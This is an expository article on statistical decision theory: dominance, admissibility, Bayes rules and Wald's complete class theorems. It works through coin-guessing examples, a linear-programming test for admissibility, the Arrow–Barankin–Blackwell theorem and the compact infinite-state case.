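# Blackwell admissibility and the complete class theorems

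## Loss, risk and what it means for one rule to dominate another

Statistical decision theory is the branch of statistics that evaluates ways of using data by the losses they lead to. A decision rule specifies in advance what to do for each possible set of data. One rule dominates another if its expected loss is no higher in any state of the world and lower in at least one. A rule is admissible if no available rule dominates it. Abraham Wald, a statistician at Columbia University, developed the theory between 1939 and 1950. He and his successors proved the complete class theorems, which connect the admissible rules with the rules that minimise expected loss under some probability distribution over the states.

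### The parts of a decision problem

Wald's *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950) gives the example of a buyer who must accept or reject a lot of manufactured units. An unknown proportion p of the units is defective. Inspecting every unit would cost too much, so the buyer inspects a random sample. The possible values of p make up the parameter space Θ, and θ stands for a single state in it. The sample result x is the data, and it has probability P(x | θ) when the state is θ. The two actions are acceptance and rejection, and the loss L(θ, a) is the cost of taking action a when the state is θ. Wald proposed a break-even proportion p₀. Acceptance costs nothing up to p₀ and c₁(p − p₀) above it, while rejection costs c₂(p₀ − p) below p₀ and nothing otherwise.

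Wald conceded that such figures are harder to find when the action is to accept or reject a scientific hypothesis. For those cases he suggested a loss of 0 for a correct decision and 1 for a wrong one.

A decision rule δ is a map from the data to an action, for example "reject if more than two of the fifty sampled units are defective". A randomised rule maps the data to a probability distribution over actions, and the statistician draws her action from that distribution. Wald's rules also specified which observations to make and when to stop, and he added the cost of observation to the loss. Problems in which the statistician decides beforehand what to observe are a special case.

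### The risk function

The loss from a rule depends on the data that happen to turn up, so statisticians compare rules by their average loss. The risk function of a rule δ is

R(θ, δ) = Σₓ P(x | θ) L(θ, δ(x)),

the expected loss over the data that θ would produce, with an integral in place of the sum for continuous data. For a randomised rule the average runs over the draw of the action as well. The risk is a function of θ and not a single number, and most of the difficulty of the subject comes from this.

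A coin's probability of heads is either 0.3 or 0.7. The statistician sees one toss and guesses which probability is correct, with a loss of 1 for a wrong guess. There are four nonrandomised rules, since a rule can assign either guess to each of the two outcomes.

| Rule | Guess after heads | Guess after tails | Risk if θ = 0.3 | Risk if θ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |
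| Always 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
| Follow the toss | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Contradict the toss | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Following the toss leads to a wrong guess with probability 0.3 in either state. The guess is wrong exactly when the coin lands heads in the state 0.3 or tails in the state 0.7.

By randomising, the statistician can also achieve any risks between these four points. If she picks "always 0.7" or "follow the toss" with equal chances, her risks are the averages of the two rules' risks, (0.65, 0.15). She gets the same risks by guessing 0.7 after heads and letting a second, fair coin choose her guess after tails. Wald relied on the general form of this equivalence, that drawing a whole rule at random before seeing the data amounts to using some rule that randomises afterwards.

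### Dominance and admissibility

A rule δ′ dominates δ if R(θ, δ′) ≤ R(θ, δ) for every θ in Θ and R(θ, δ′) < R(θ, δ) for at least one. Following the toss dominates contradicting it, since the risk of following is 0.3 in both states and the risk of contradicting is 0.7. Neither "always 0.3" nor "follow the toss" dominates the other, because the first has lower risk if θ is 0.3 and the second has lower risk if θ is 0.7.

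Wald called a dominating rule "uniformly better", and he illustrated the idea with two ways of deciding whether the mean θ of a normal distribution with variance 1 is below zero. The statistician has nine independent observations and can use the sign of either their average or their median. A wrong decision incurs a loss of 1, except when θ is within a small distance ρ of zero, where either decision incurs no loss. The two rules have equal risk inside that band, and the average has lower risk everywhere outside it. At θ = 0.5, for example, if ρ < 0.5, the average gives the wrong answer in 6.7% of samples and the median in 11.0%. The average therefore dominates the median, even though their risks are equal in some states.

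A rule is admissible if no available rule dominates it. Following the toss is admissible because its risks in the two states sum to 0.6, and a rule that dominated it would need a smaller sum, which no rule has. If a rule guesses 0.7 after heads, that adds 0.3 to the sum, because the guess is wrong in the state where heads has probability 0.3, while a guess of 0.3 adds 0.7. The same holds for tails with the guesses exchanged, so the risks of any rule, randomised or not, sum to at least 0.6.

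"Always 0.3" is also admissible, because it is the only rule with zero risk when θ is 0.3. *Decision Theory* (2003), a set of lecture notes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, includes an exercise on estimating the mean θ of a normal distribution under squared error loss. An estimator that ignores the data and always returns the same number, such as 5, is admissible. A rule that dominated it would need zero risk at θ = 5, so it would have to return 5 with probability one when θ = 5. But an event that has probability zero under one normal mean has probability zero under all of them, so that rule would return 5 with probability one for every θ and have the same risk function as the constant estimator. Evans (2026) tells his students in *Theory of Statistical Inference* that inadmissibility counts strongly against a rule, but admissibility is not necessarily a merit.

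Extended admissibility is a weaker condition. A rule satisfies it if no available rule improves on it by at least some fixed positive amount at every θ.

### What the verdict depends on

Whether a rule is admissible depends on the parameter space Θ as well as on the rule. Suppose the statistician learns that the coin's probability of heads is 0.3, so Θ shrinks to one point. "Follow the toss" still has risk 0.3, and "always 0.3", with risk 0, now dominates it.

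Whether one rule dominates another also depends on the loss function. If the statistician can decline to guess for a loss of 0.2, whatever the value of θ, then declining has risks (0.2, 0.2) and dominates following the toss. Raising that loss to 0.4 makes following the toss dominate declining.

Admissibility also depends on which rules are allowed. If the only candidates are "always 0.3", "always 0.7" and "contradict the toss", none dominates another, so all three are admissible, even the perverse third rule. If mixtures are allowed, a fair draw between the two constant rules has risks (0.5, 0.5) and dominates "contradict the toss", which has risks (0.7, 0.7). Duanmu and Roy (2016), in *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk*, build this dependence into their definition by calling a rule admissible "among" a stated class. Their own class contains only rules with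 finite risk. That would be awkward for a forecaster whose loss is minus the logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened, since a forecast of zero can make her loss infinite. Wald wanted to leave room for restricted classes. If one kind of error leads to deaths and another costs money, the experimenter may prefer to cap the probability of the first and compare only the rules that respect the cap.

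Comparing rules by risk assumes that the mean is the right summary of their losses. A rule whose loss is always 0.5 has the same risk as one whose loss is 0 or 1 with equal probability. *Statistical Decision Theory Respecting Stochastic Dominance* (2023) compares whole distributions of loss instead. It describes eliminating inadmissible rules as uncontroversial but finds no consensus on how to choose among the rest.

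### Priors and Bayes rules

One way to choose a rule is to weight the states by a prior π, which is a probability distribution over Θ. Averaging a rule's risk function over π gives a single number, Σ π(θ) R(θ, δ), or the corresponding integral. A rule that minimizes this average is a Bayes rule for π, and the minimum is the Bayes risk.

In the coin problem, let w be the prior probability that θ is 0.3. The average risk is then 1 − w for "always 0.3", w for "always 0.7", 0.3 for following the toss and 0.7 for contradicting it. Following the toss is therefore a Bayes rule whenever w lies between 0.3 and 0.7. Below that range the Bayes rule is "always 0.7", and above it "always 0.3". At w = 0.3, "always 0.7" and "follow the toss" tie, as do all mixtures of the two. Contradicting the toss is not a Bayes rule for any prior.

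There is no need to list every rule in order to find a Bayes rule. The average risk splits into one term for each possible x, so the statistician can minimise it outcome by outcome, choosing for each x the action that minimises

Σ π(θ) P(x | θ) L(θ, a), summed over θ.

Up to a constant factor, this is the expected loss under the posterior distribution, which Bayes' formula gives once x is known. For two hypotheses with prior probabilities g₁ and g₂ and a loss of 1 for a wrong choice, Wald showed that the rule is to accept the second hypothesis if the data are more than g₁/g₂ times as probable under it as under the first. Heads is 7/3 times as probable under 0.7 as under 0.3, so the right guess after heads is 0.7 as long as w/(1 − w) is below 7/3, or equivalently w is below 0.7.

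Wald wrote that in many problems one cannot assume that a prior distribution exists, and that where one does exist, the experimenter usually does not know it. He introduced Bayes rules mainly because they appear in his theorems about admissibility. The simplest of these theorems is that, with finitely many states, every admissible rule is a Bayes rule for some prior.

### Complete classes

A class C of rules is complete if every rule outside C is dominated by some rule in C. Someone who judges rules by their risk functions can then ignore everything outside C. The class is essentially complete if, for every rule outside C, some rule in C has risk at least as low at every θ. This condition is weaker because it allows the two rules to have the same risk function.

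Every complete class contains all the admissible rules. Let C be complete and δ admissible. If δ were outside C, some member of C would dominate it, and δ would not be admissible.

An essentially complete class can leave out an admissible rule, but only if it contains another rule with the same risk function. Suppose the statistician sees two tosses of the coin instead of one. "Follow the first toss" and "follow the second toss" both have risks (0.3, 0.3). Both are admissible by the same argument as before, because the four possible outcomes contribute at least 0.09, 0.21, 0.21 and 0.09 to the sum of any rule's risks, for a total of at least 0.6. A complete class must contain both rules, but an essentially complete class can contain just one.

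Essential completeness also explains why textbooks on estimation say little about randomised estimators. Under squared error, the expected loss of a randomly drawn estimate is the squared error of its mean plus its variance, so replacing the draw with its mean never increases the expected loss. Duanmu and Roy prove more generally that, for any loss convex in the action, the nonrandomised rules form an essentially complete class among finite mixtures of nonrandomised rules.

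A complete class is minimal if no proper subclass of it is complete. If a minimal complete class exists, it consists of exactly the admissible rules. It contains all of them, by the argument above. Suppose it also contained an inadmissible rule δ. Some rule dominates δ, and either that rule belongs to the class or a member of the class dominates it, so a member δ* other than δ dominates δ. Since δ* also dominates every rule that δ dominates, the class would still be complete without δ, which contradicts minimality.

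The condition "if there is one" is needed. Duanmu and Roy give a problem with a single state in which the action is any number a greater than 0 and at most 1, and the loss is a. Half of any number the statistician picks would give a smaller loss, so there are no admissible rules. The rules "choose 1", "choose 1/2", "choose 1/3" and so on form a complete class, which stays complete if any one of them is removed. A statistician facing such a problem cannot follow the advice to use only admissible rules, and part of the work in a complete class theorem is to state conditions that exclude such problems.

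### Origin and name

Before Wald, statisticians had separate theories for testing hypotheses and for estimating quantities, chiefly those of Ronald Fisher and of Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson. Wald's 1939 paper treated both as cases of one problem, with a general set of actions, a loss and a risk function. By 1945 he had recognised the link with John von Neumann's theory of two-person games, in which Nature picks θ and the statistician picks the rule. Wald credits the idea of a complete class, and the first result about one, to Erich Lehmann. Soon afterwards, Wald's *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions* (1947) showed that under weak conditions the Bayes rules form an essentially complete class. In two further papers, of 1947 and 1949, he extended the theory to experiments carried out in several stages. His 1950 book made the design of the experiment (the choice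 of what to observe) part of the decision problem.

The name "Blackwell admissible" is recent. Polson and Zantedeschi (2026) use it in *Bayes with No Shame* for Wald's ordinary notion of admissibility, after the mathematician David Blackwell. It differs from two other notions linked with him. The first is the ordering of experiments by the losses they make attainable, which Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman introduced and Blackwell developed in *Comparison of Experiments* (1951). The second is the approachability theorem of *An analog of the minimax theorem for vector payoffs* (1956), which is about steering the average payoff of a repeated game towards a chosen set.

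According to Amstat News' *David H. Blackwell (1919–2010)*, Blackwell came to the subject after he heard the statistician M. A. Girshick announce a theorem, thought it false and sent him a counterexample. The counterexample was wrong, but Girshick invited him to lunch, and they worked together for about a dozen years. Their 1954 book, *Theory of Games and Statistical Decisions*, rebuilt Wald's theory around its connection with games. It kept to finite and discrete problems, where proving the main theorem takes little more than a picture of a convex set.

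## Finitely many states: why every admissible rule is a Bayes rule

When there are finitely many states θ₁, …, θₖ, a rule's risk function is a list of k numbers, called its risk vector. The risk set S contains the risk vectors of all the available rules. With two states, S is a region of the plane, and a drawing of it shows most of the argument that connects admissible rules with priors.

### The risk set of the coin problem

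Each rule corresponds to a point, with its risk when θ = 0.3 on the horizontal axis and its risk when θ = 0.7 on the vertical axis. "Always 0.3" is the point (0, 1), "always 0.7" is (1, 0), following the toss is (0.3, 0.3) and contradicting it is (0.7, 0.7).

Randomising fills in the space between these points, because the risk vector of a mixture of two rules lies on the straight segment between the two rules' risk vectors. A set is convex if it contains the whole segment between any two of its points. The risk set is therefore convex in every problem that allows mixtures, and for the coin it is the quadrilateral with corners at the four points.

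A rule dominates δ if its risk vector differs from δ's and is no higher and no further right. So δ is admissible exactly when S has no other point in the quarter-plane below and to the left of δ's risk vector. The points of S with this property make up its lower boundary. For the coin, the lower boundary consists of two edges, one from (0, 1) to (0.3, 0.3) and one from there to (1, 0). The points on the two upper edges, which meet at (0.7, 0.7), are inadmissible except for the endpoints on the axes.

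Now give the state 0.3 a prior probability of w. The risk vectors (x, y) with average risk c form the line wx + (1 − w)y = c. Rougier (2017), in *Statistical Decision Theory*, finds the Bayes rules by starting with c so low that the line misses S, and raising c until the line first touches S. The points of contact are the Bayes rules for that prior.

The line has slope −w/(1 − w), and the two lower edges have slopes −7/3 and −3/7. The line first touches S at the corner (0.3, 0.3) when its slope is between those of the edges, that is, when w/(1 − w) is between 3/7 and 7/3. Following the toss is therefore a Bayes rule for a whole range of priors, exactly those with w between 0.3 and 0.7, which agrees with the direct comparison of average risks. At w = 0.3, where "always 0.7" and following the toss tie, the line lies along the whole lower right edge, so every mixture of the two is an admissible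 Bayes rule for that prior. The proper mixtures are Bayes for no other prior.

### The theorem and its proof

If Θ is finite, all risks are finite and the statistician may randomise, then every admissible rule is a Bayes rule for some prior on Θ.

The proof takes an admissible rule δ* with risk vector r* and constructs a prior for it.

1. Let S₊ be the set of all vectors that some rule matches or beats in every coordinate. In other words, add to each point of S every vector with no negative coordinates (the positive orthant). S₊ is convex, because if two rules match or beat two vectors, a mixture of the rules matches or beats the same mixture of the vectors.

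2. The point r* is not in the interior of S₊. If it were, one could subtract some small ε > 0 from all its coordinates and still be in S₊. Some rule would then have risk at most r*ⱼ − ε in every state θⱼ, and it would dominate δ*.

3. By the supporting hyperplane theorem, a point of a convex set that is not in its interior has a hyperplane through it with the whole set on one side. (A hyperplane is a line when k = 2 and a plane when k = 3.) So there are numbers π₁, …, πₖ, not all zero, such that Σ πⱼsⱼ ≥ Σ πⱼr*ⱼ for every s in S₊. These numbers are the coordinates of the hyperplane's normal, the direction perpendicular to it.

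4. None of the πⱼ is negative. Raising the j-th coordinate of r* by t > 0 gives another point of S₊, and for that point the inequality reduces to tπⱼ ≥ 0.

5. Divide the πⱼ by their sum, so that they add up to 1 and form a prior. Since S lies inside S₊, the inequality holds for the risk vector of every rule, and δ* therefore minimises average risk under this prior.

The first step ensures that the weights are nonnegative. The rule that contradicts the toss has risk vector (0.7, 0.7), which is also on the boundary of S, and a line through it has all of S on one side. But S is below that line, so the inequality would need negative weights. In S₊ the same point is in the interior, so no line through it has all of S₊ on one side, and the argument does not apply.

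Polson and Zantedeschi assume enough regularity to make S₊ closed before they apply the hyperplane theorem. In finitely many dimensions, the theorem also holds for convex sets that are not closed, so the result does not require this assumption. Chaganty (1986), in *On The Elementary Theorems of Decision Theory*, states the result with no condition on the shape of the risk set. The hyperplane proof does require finite risks, since a vector with an infinite coordinate is not a point of k-dimensional space.

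The second step needs only extended admissibility, a weaker condition than admissibility, which says that no rule improves on δ* by a fixed ε > 0 in every state. Conversely, every Bayes rule is extended admissible, because a rule that improved on it by ε in every state would lower the average risk by ε, and a Bayes rule already has the lowest average risk under its prior. So with finitely many states, the Bayes rules are exactly the extended admissible rules. Game theorists have the same result with the opponent's mixed strategy (a probability distribution over moves) in place of the prior. According to *A Primer on Strategic Games* (2011), a pure strategy in a finite two-player game is a best response to some mixed strategy unless another mixed strategy does strictly better against every move by the opponent.

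If we also assume that S is closed and losses are nonnegative, then admissible rules exist and every inadmissible rule is dominated by an admissible one. To see this, take an inadmissible rule with risk vector r. Among the points of S whose coordinates are all no larger than the corresponding coordinates of r, choose one with the smallest coordinate sum. Such a point exists because these points form a closed and bounded set. Any rule that dominated the chosen one would also have a risk vector in this set, with a smaller sum, so the chosen rule is admissible. It also dominates the original rule. The admissible rules therefore form a complete class, and so do the Bayes rules, which include them.

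Chaganty weakens the condition, requiring only that the closure of S have at least one lower boundary point and that S contain all such points. He also gives an example in which S lacks one of them. There, S consists of the origin and all points (x, y) with x > 0 and −x − 1 ≤ y ≤ 0, where negative risks represent gains. The point (0, −1) would dominate the origin, but no rule attains it, so the origin is admissible. The other admissible points are those on the line y = −x − 1 with x > 0. The admissible rules still form a minimal complete class, so his condition is sufficient but not necessary.

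### When a Bayes rule is admissible

The converse of the theorem needs a further condition, and either of two simple ones is enough. The first is that the prior has full support, so that πⱼ > 0 for every j. Let δ be a Bayes rule for such a prior, with finite average risk, and suppose that δ′ dominated it. Then no term in the sum Σ πⱼR(θⱼ, δ′) would be larger than the corresponding term for δ, and at least one would be smaller. The average risk of δ′ would be lower than that of δ, which is impossible because δ minimizes average risk, so δ is admissible.

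The second condition allows priors with zeros. Suppose that all the Bayes rules for π have the same risk vector. A rule that dominated one of them would have an average risk no higher than the minimum, so it would also be a Bayes rule for π. It would then have the same risk vector as the rule it dominated, which is impossible. For example, "always 0.3" is the only Bayes rule for a statistician who is certain that θ is 0.3, so it is admissible.

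Both conditions are special cases of a lemma in Stepniak's *Admissible Linear Estimators in a Linear Model with the Natural Parameter Space* (1986). Let Θ₀ be the set of states to which π gives positive mass. A Bayes rule for π is admissible if and only if no rule with the same risks on Θ₀ dominates it. A dominating rule cannot have lower risk anywhere in Θ₀, because its average risk under π would then be lower than the Bayes rule's, so it can improve only on states outside Θ₀.

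A small change to the coin problem shows that such improvements can exist. Coin A has tails on both sides, and coin B lands heads with probability 0.7. The statistician sees one toss of one of these coins and says which coin it was, again with a loss of 1 for a wrong answer.

| Rule | Risk if the coin is A | Risk if the coin is B |
|---|---|---|
| Always say A | 0 | 1 |
| Always say B | 1 | 0 |
| Say B on heads, A on tails | 0 | 0.3 |
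| Say A on heads, B on tails | 1 | 0.7 |

If the statistician is certain that the coin is A, "always say A" is a Bayes rule, since its average risk is zero. But saying B on heads also has an average risk of zero, and it dominates "always say A" because it keeps the risk at zero if the coin is A and reduces it from 1 to 0.3 if the coin is B. In the drawing, the risk set has a vertical left edge from (0, 0.3) to (0, 1). The line for this prior is also vertical and touches the whole edge, but only the lowest point of the edge is admissible.

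Someone who is certain of A gives heads probability zero, so Bayes' formula gives her no posterior after heads and she can say anything. If her prior gives B any positive mass, she must say B after heads, because heads then proves that the coin is B. A second prior used only to break ties has the same effect. Saying B on heads is a Bayes rule whenever the mass on A is at least 3/13, or about 0.23.

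### Testing admissibility with a linear program

If the possible data, the actions and the states are all finite in number, a computer can decide whether a rule is admissible. A randomised rule is then a table of probabilities q(a | x), one for each action a and outcome x. Its risk in state θⱼ is

Rⱼ(q) = Σₓ Σₐ P(x | θⱼ) q(a | x) L(θⱼ, a),

which is linear in the entries of the table. To test a rule with risks r*₁, …, r*ₖ, solve the following problem:

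maximise Σⱼ (r*ⱼ − Rⱼ(q))

subject to Rⱼ(q) ≤ r*ⱼ for every j, q(a | x) ≥ 0, and Σₐ q(a | x) = 1 for every x.

This is a linear program because it maximises a linear function under linear constraints. The rule under test satisfies the constraints, so the maximum is at least zero. If the maximum is positive, the solution dominates the rule under test, and if it is zero, no rule does. When the rule under test is to contradict the toss, the solution is to follow the toss, and the maximum is 1.4 − 0.6 = 0.8.

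Conitzer and Sandholm, in *Complexity of (Iterated) Dominance*, give the same program for strategies in a game and point out that a computer can solve it in polynomial time. Allowing randomised rules keeps the program small. With ten possible outcomes and two actions there are 1,024 nonrandomised rules, but the table q has only 20 entries. Conitzer and Sandholm also study Bayesian games, in which a strategy assigns an action to each private signal, much as a decision rule assigns one to each outcome. One linear program is again enough to decide whether some mixed strategy dominates a given strategy, but deciding whether some pure strategy does is NP-complete, so no fast general method is known.

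The linear program also yields a prior. Every linear program has a dual, a companion program with one variable for each constraint of the original, and if the original has a finite optimum, the dual attains the same value. Here the constraint on the risk in state θⱼ contributes a variable yⱼ ≥ 0. Writing uⱼ = 1 + yⱼ turns the dual into this problem:

choose weights uⱼ ≥ 1 to minimise Σⱼ uⱼr*ⱼ − min Σⱼ uⱼRⱼ(q), where the inner minimum is over all rules q.

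The first sum is the weighted risk of the rule under test, and the second is the lowest weighted risk that any rule achieves. If the rule is admissible, the original program has value zero, so there are weights for which the two sums are equal. Dividing these weights by their sum gives a prior under which the rule is Bayes. This prior has full support because every weight is at least 1. For "always 0.3" in the original coin problem, the weights 7/3 and 1 work, and they give prior probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3.

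So when everything is finite, a rule is admissible if and only if it is a Bayes rule for some full-support prior. *A Primer on Strategic Games* gives the analogous result for games: some mixed strategy weakly dominates a pure strategy if and only if the pure strategy is not a best response to any totally mixed strategy (one that gives every move positive probability).

One can also search the priors directly. Drynan (1988), in *Determining Statistical Dominance by Linear Programming*, maximises the margin by which an act beats its best rival, over all allowed probabilities of the states. A positive maximum proves the act admissible, and a negative one shows that it is not optimal under any of these probabilities. A maximum of zero does not settle whether the act is admissible. In the problem with two tosses, "Follow the first toss" has a maximum of zero because following the second toss has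 the same risks, and it is admissible, but "Always say A" also has a maximum of zero and is inadmissible.

### What a curved boundary changes

Rougier states that admissible rules and Bayes rules for positive priors are equivalent, assuming only that Θ is finite, which is too general. His drawing shows a polygon, which results from having finitely many nonrandomised rules. If the statistician can choose from a continuum of actions, the lower boundary can be curved, and an admissible rule may then not be Bayes for any positive prior.

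Suppose the coin's probability of heads, θ, is 0.3 or 0.7 and there are no data. The statistician announces a forecast p for the next toss and loses the squared difference between p and the outcome, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0. Her risk is (p − θ)² + θ(1 − θ), and the second term is 0.21 in both states. As p goes from 0.3 to 0.7, the risk vector moves along a curve from (0.21, 0.37) through (0.25, 0.25) to (0.37, 0.21).

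Forecasting 0.3 is admissible, because every other forecast, randomised or not, has a risk above 0.21 when θ = 0.3. If the prior puts probability w on θ = 0.3, the Bayes forecast is the prior mean, 0.3w + 0.7(1 − w) = 0.7 − 0.4w, which equals 0.3 only if w = 1. So forecasting 0.3 is a Bayes rule only under a point mass, a prior with all its mass on one state.

The tradeoff between the risks in the two states near p = 0.3 explains this. Moving the forecast up by ε raises the risk by ε² if θ is 0.3 and lowers it by 0.8ε − ε² if θ is 0.7. With ε = 0.01, the risk rises by 0.0001 in one state and falls by 0.0079 in the other, 79 times as much, and this ratio grows without limit as ε shrinks. So if the forecaster gives the state 0.7 any positive probability, a small enough move lowers her expected risk. At a corner of a polygon, the ratio is bounded. In the guessing problem, moving from "always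 0.3" towards following the toss raises the risk by 0.3 if θ is 0.3 for every 0.7 by which it lowers the risk if θ is 0.7. With a prior of 0.8 on the state 0.3, the move therefore raises the expected risk.

The dual program fails in a corresponding way. For weights u₁ and u₂, the weighted risk of forecasting 0.3 exceeds the minimum by 0.16u₂²/(u₁ + u₂). With u₂ = 1, this excess approaches zero as u₁ grows, but no finite weights make it zero.

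### Admissible points as limits

The forecast 0.3 is still a limit of Bayes rules for full-support priors. The Bayes forecast is 0.304 when w = 0.99, and it approaches 0.3 as w approaches 1. Kenneth Arrow, Edward Barankin and David Blackwell proved in 1953 that whenever the risk set is a compact (closed and bounded) convex set in k-dimensional space, every point of its lower boundary is a limit of points that are Bayes for full-support priors. Economists call this the ABB theorem. *ABB Theorems* (Daniilidis, De Bernardi and Miglierina, 2024) explains that economists use it to approximate an optimal allocation of goods by allocations that a system of prices supports, where the prices correspond to the prior.

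Von Neumann's minimax theorem gives a short proof. Let r* be a point of the lower boundary. For each whole number n ≥ k, consider a game in which the statistician picks a point r of S and Nature picks a prior π with mass at least 1/n on every state. The statistician tries to minimize, and Nature to maximize, the payoff Σ πⱼ(rⱼ − r*ⱼ), which is the average risk of r minus that of r*. Both choice sets are compact and convex and the payoff is linear in each choice, so the game has an equilibrium (rₙ, πₙ).

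At the equilibrium, rₙ minimises average risk under πₙ, so it is a Bayes point for a full-support prior. The statistician could have made the payment zero by picking r*, so her equilibrium choice rₙ keeps the payment to Nature at or below zero. The average risk of rₙ is therefore no higher than that of r* under any prior Nature can choose.

As n grows, these come to include every full-support prior. Since S is compact, the points rₙ have at least one limit point in S, and its average risk is no higher than that of r* under every full-support prior. By continuity the same holds for every prior, including the point masses, so the limit point has risk no higher than r* in every state. But no point in S dominates r*, so the limit point is r*. Daniilidis and colleagues sketch a proof that replaces the orthant with slightly wider cones, finds a point that is optimal relative to each cone, and then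 shrinks the cones back to the orthant.

Peleg (1972) gave another proof in *Topological properties of the efficient point set* and used the theorem to show that the admissible points of a closed convex set form a contractible set, one that can shrink continuously to a single point. The admissible points are therefore all in one piece. In Chaganty's example, where the risk set is not closed, they form two pieces.

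The ABB theorem does not imply that every limit of full-support Bayes points is admissible. Che, Kim and colleagues (2020) prove in a footnote to *Characterizing Pareto Optima* that every such limit is admissible when there are two states. Let the points rₙ converge to r. If their priors have a full-support limit, r is a Bayes point for that prior and thus admissible. Otherwise the priors concentrate on one state, say the first, and r has the lowest possible risk there. If some v dominated r, it would have the same risk in the first state and a lower risk in the second. No rₙ has lower risk than v in the first state, and each rₙ is admissible, so its risk in the second state can be no higher than v's. The risk of rₙ in the second state would then be below that of r by at least a fixed amount, so the rₙ could not converge to r.

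With three states, a limit of admissible rules can be inadmissible. One can turn Stepniak's counterexample into a decision problem with no data. The statistician either picks an angle α from 0° to 90°, with losses 1 − cos α, 1 − sin α and 1 in the three states, or takes a fallback action with losses 0, 1 and 0. The angle 0° has losses 0, 1 and 1, so the fallback dominates it. But any angle α strictly between 0° and 90° is a Bayes choice for positive weights proportional to cos α, sin α and 1 − cos α. Under these weights, an angle β has a weighted loss of 1 + sin α − cos(α − β). This is smallest at β = α, where it equals sin α, and the fallback's weighted loss is also sin α. Since the weights are positive, all these angles are admissible, but as α shrinks to 0° they converge to the inadmissible angle 0°.

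For compact risk sets, four classes of rules are now in play, each of which contains the one before it.

| Class | A rule that belongs to it but not to the class before |
|---|---|
| Bayes for a full-support prior | |
| Admissible | Forecasting 0.3 under squared error |
| Limit of Bayes rules for full-support priors | The angle 0° |
| Bayes for some prior | "Always say A" with the two-tailed coin |

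Che and colleagues derive the same four classes for Pareto optima, allocations where any change that helps one person harms another. They find that if the set of possible utilities is a polyhedron, positive weights on everyone are enough to reach every Pareto optimum, which agrees with the linear program's result.

The limiting rule in the angle example is inadmissible because the prior weight on the third state, the only one in which the fallback is better than the angle 0°, shrinks too fast relative to the weight on the second. It is about 9% of the second weight at α = 10° and under 1% at 1°. Stepniak shows that the limiting rule is admissible if the priors approach their limit along a straight line. Let τ be any prior and σ a full-support prior, and let rules that are Bayes for the priors (τ + cₙσ)/(1 + cₙ) converge as the positive numbers cₙ go to zero. If risk is continuous in the rule,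 the limit is a Bayes rule for τ. Any rule d that dominated it would also be Bayes for τ and would have strictly lower average risk under σ. By continuity, rules far enough along the sequence would do worse than d under σ and no better under τ, so they could not be Bayes for the mixtures. In the angle example, a straight-line approach keeps the second and third weights in a fixed ratio, and the fallback becomes the Bayes rule once both are small.

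With infinitely many states, admissible rules may not even be limits of this kind. Daniilidis and colleagues work with infinite sequences r₁, r₂, … whose squares have a finite sum. Their example, in terms of risk, is the set of sequences of length at most 1 in which r₁ ≥ rₙ² for every n ≥ 2, where negative values are again gains. The zero sequence is admissible, since a sequence that dominated it would need r₁ = 0, which would make all its other terms zero too. It is not Bayes for any positive weights, because the sequence (t, −√t, 0, 0, …) has a lower weighted sum when t is small. No other sequence of length less than 1 is admissible, because any such sequence has r₁ > 0 and terms that tend to zero, so a term far enough out can be lowered a little without leaving the set. The zero sequence is therefore at a distance of at least 1 from every other admissible point. It is a limit of Bayes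 points only in the weaker sense that each coordinate converges separately, and the set is compact only in that sense.

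## Infinitely many states: what compactness and continuity are needed for

Most statistical problems have infinitely many states. For example, a coin's probability of heads can be any number from 0 to 1, so a rule's risk function is a curve instead of a list of k numbers. With finitely many states, we can draw a hyperplane through an admissible risk vector, use its coefficients as a prior, and minimise a sum of risks to find an admissible rule that dominates a given inadmissible one. All three steps can fail when the set of states Θ is infinite. If Θ is compact and the risk functions are continuous, the hyperplane and the prior exist again. Finding a dominating admissible rule requires the set of rules to be compact.

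### From a hyperplane to a prior

In infinitely many dimensions, two disjoint convex sets may have no hyperplane between them. They do have one if one of the sets is open, meaning that it contains a small ball around each of its points. The continuous functions strictly below r*, the risk function of the rule in question, form an open set if Θ is compact and the distance between two functions is their largest difference over Θ. This is because each function in the set stays below r* by some minimum gap, and every continuous function closer to it than that gap is also below r*. If Θ is not compact, the gap can shrink to zero, and the set may not be open.

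A hyperplane may also fail to correspond to a prior. Suppose the states are 1, 2, 3, … and every risk function has a limit as θ grows. The map from a risk function to its limit behaves like an average in that it is linear, maps nonnegative functions to nonnegative numbers, and maps the constant 1 to 1. But it gives every state zero weight, so it is not an average under any prior on these states. Adding a state ∞, where each risk function takes its limiting value, makes Θ compact, and the map is then the average under the prior that puts all its mass on ∞.

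The Riesz–Markov–Kakutani theorem generalises this repair. On a compact Hausdorff space, every linear map on the continuous functions that is nonnegative for nonnegative functions is integration against a finite measure. (In a Hausdorff space any two points have neighbourhoods that do not overlap, as in every metric space.)

The main theorem for compact problems is in the 2021 journal version of Duanmu and Roy's paper. A rule is extended Bayes if, for every ε > 0, its Bayes risk is within ε of the minimum under some prior, which may depend on ε. If Θ is compact Hausdorff, every available rule has a finite and continuous risk function, and mixtures of available rules are also available, then the extended admissible rules, the extended Bayes rules and the Bayes rules are the same.

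Every Bayes rule is extended Bayes by definition. Every extended Bayes rule is extended admissible, for the same reason that a Bayes rule is in the finite case. The remaining step is to find a prior for which an extended admissible rule δ*, with risk function r*, is Bayes.

1. Let N be the set of continuous functions that are strictly below r* at every θ. It is convex and open. It contains no rule's risk function, because such a rule would improve on δ* by a minimum gap everywhere.

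2. The set of risk functions is convex too, so a hyperplane separates it from N. That is, there is a nonzero continuous linear map ψ with ψ(f) ≤ ψ(r) for every f in N and every risk function r. Since r* − ε is in N for every ε > 0, letting ε go to zero gives ψ(r*) ≤ ψ(r).

3. Let g be a nonnegative continuous function. For every t > 0, r* − ε − tg is in N, so ψ(r*) − εψ(1) − tψ(g) ≤ ψ(r*). If ψ(g) were negative, this would fail for large t.

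4. By the Riesz–Markov–Kakutani theorem, ψ is integration against a finite measure. Dividing the measure by its total mass gives a prior, and δ* minimises average risk under it.

Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi (2021), in *Aggregation of Pareto optimal models*, use nearly the same argument for admissible rules. They also assume that the risk set contains its lower boundary, which is unnecessary if N contains only functions strictly below r*. Duanmu and Roy prove the theorem differently, using an enlarged number system that contains infinitesimals.

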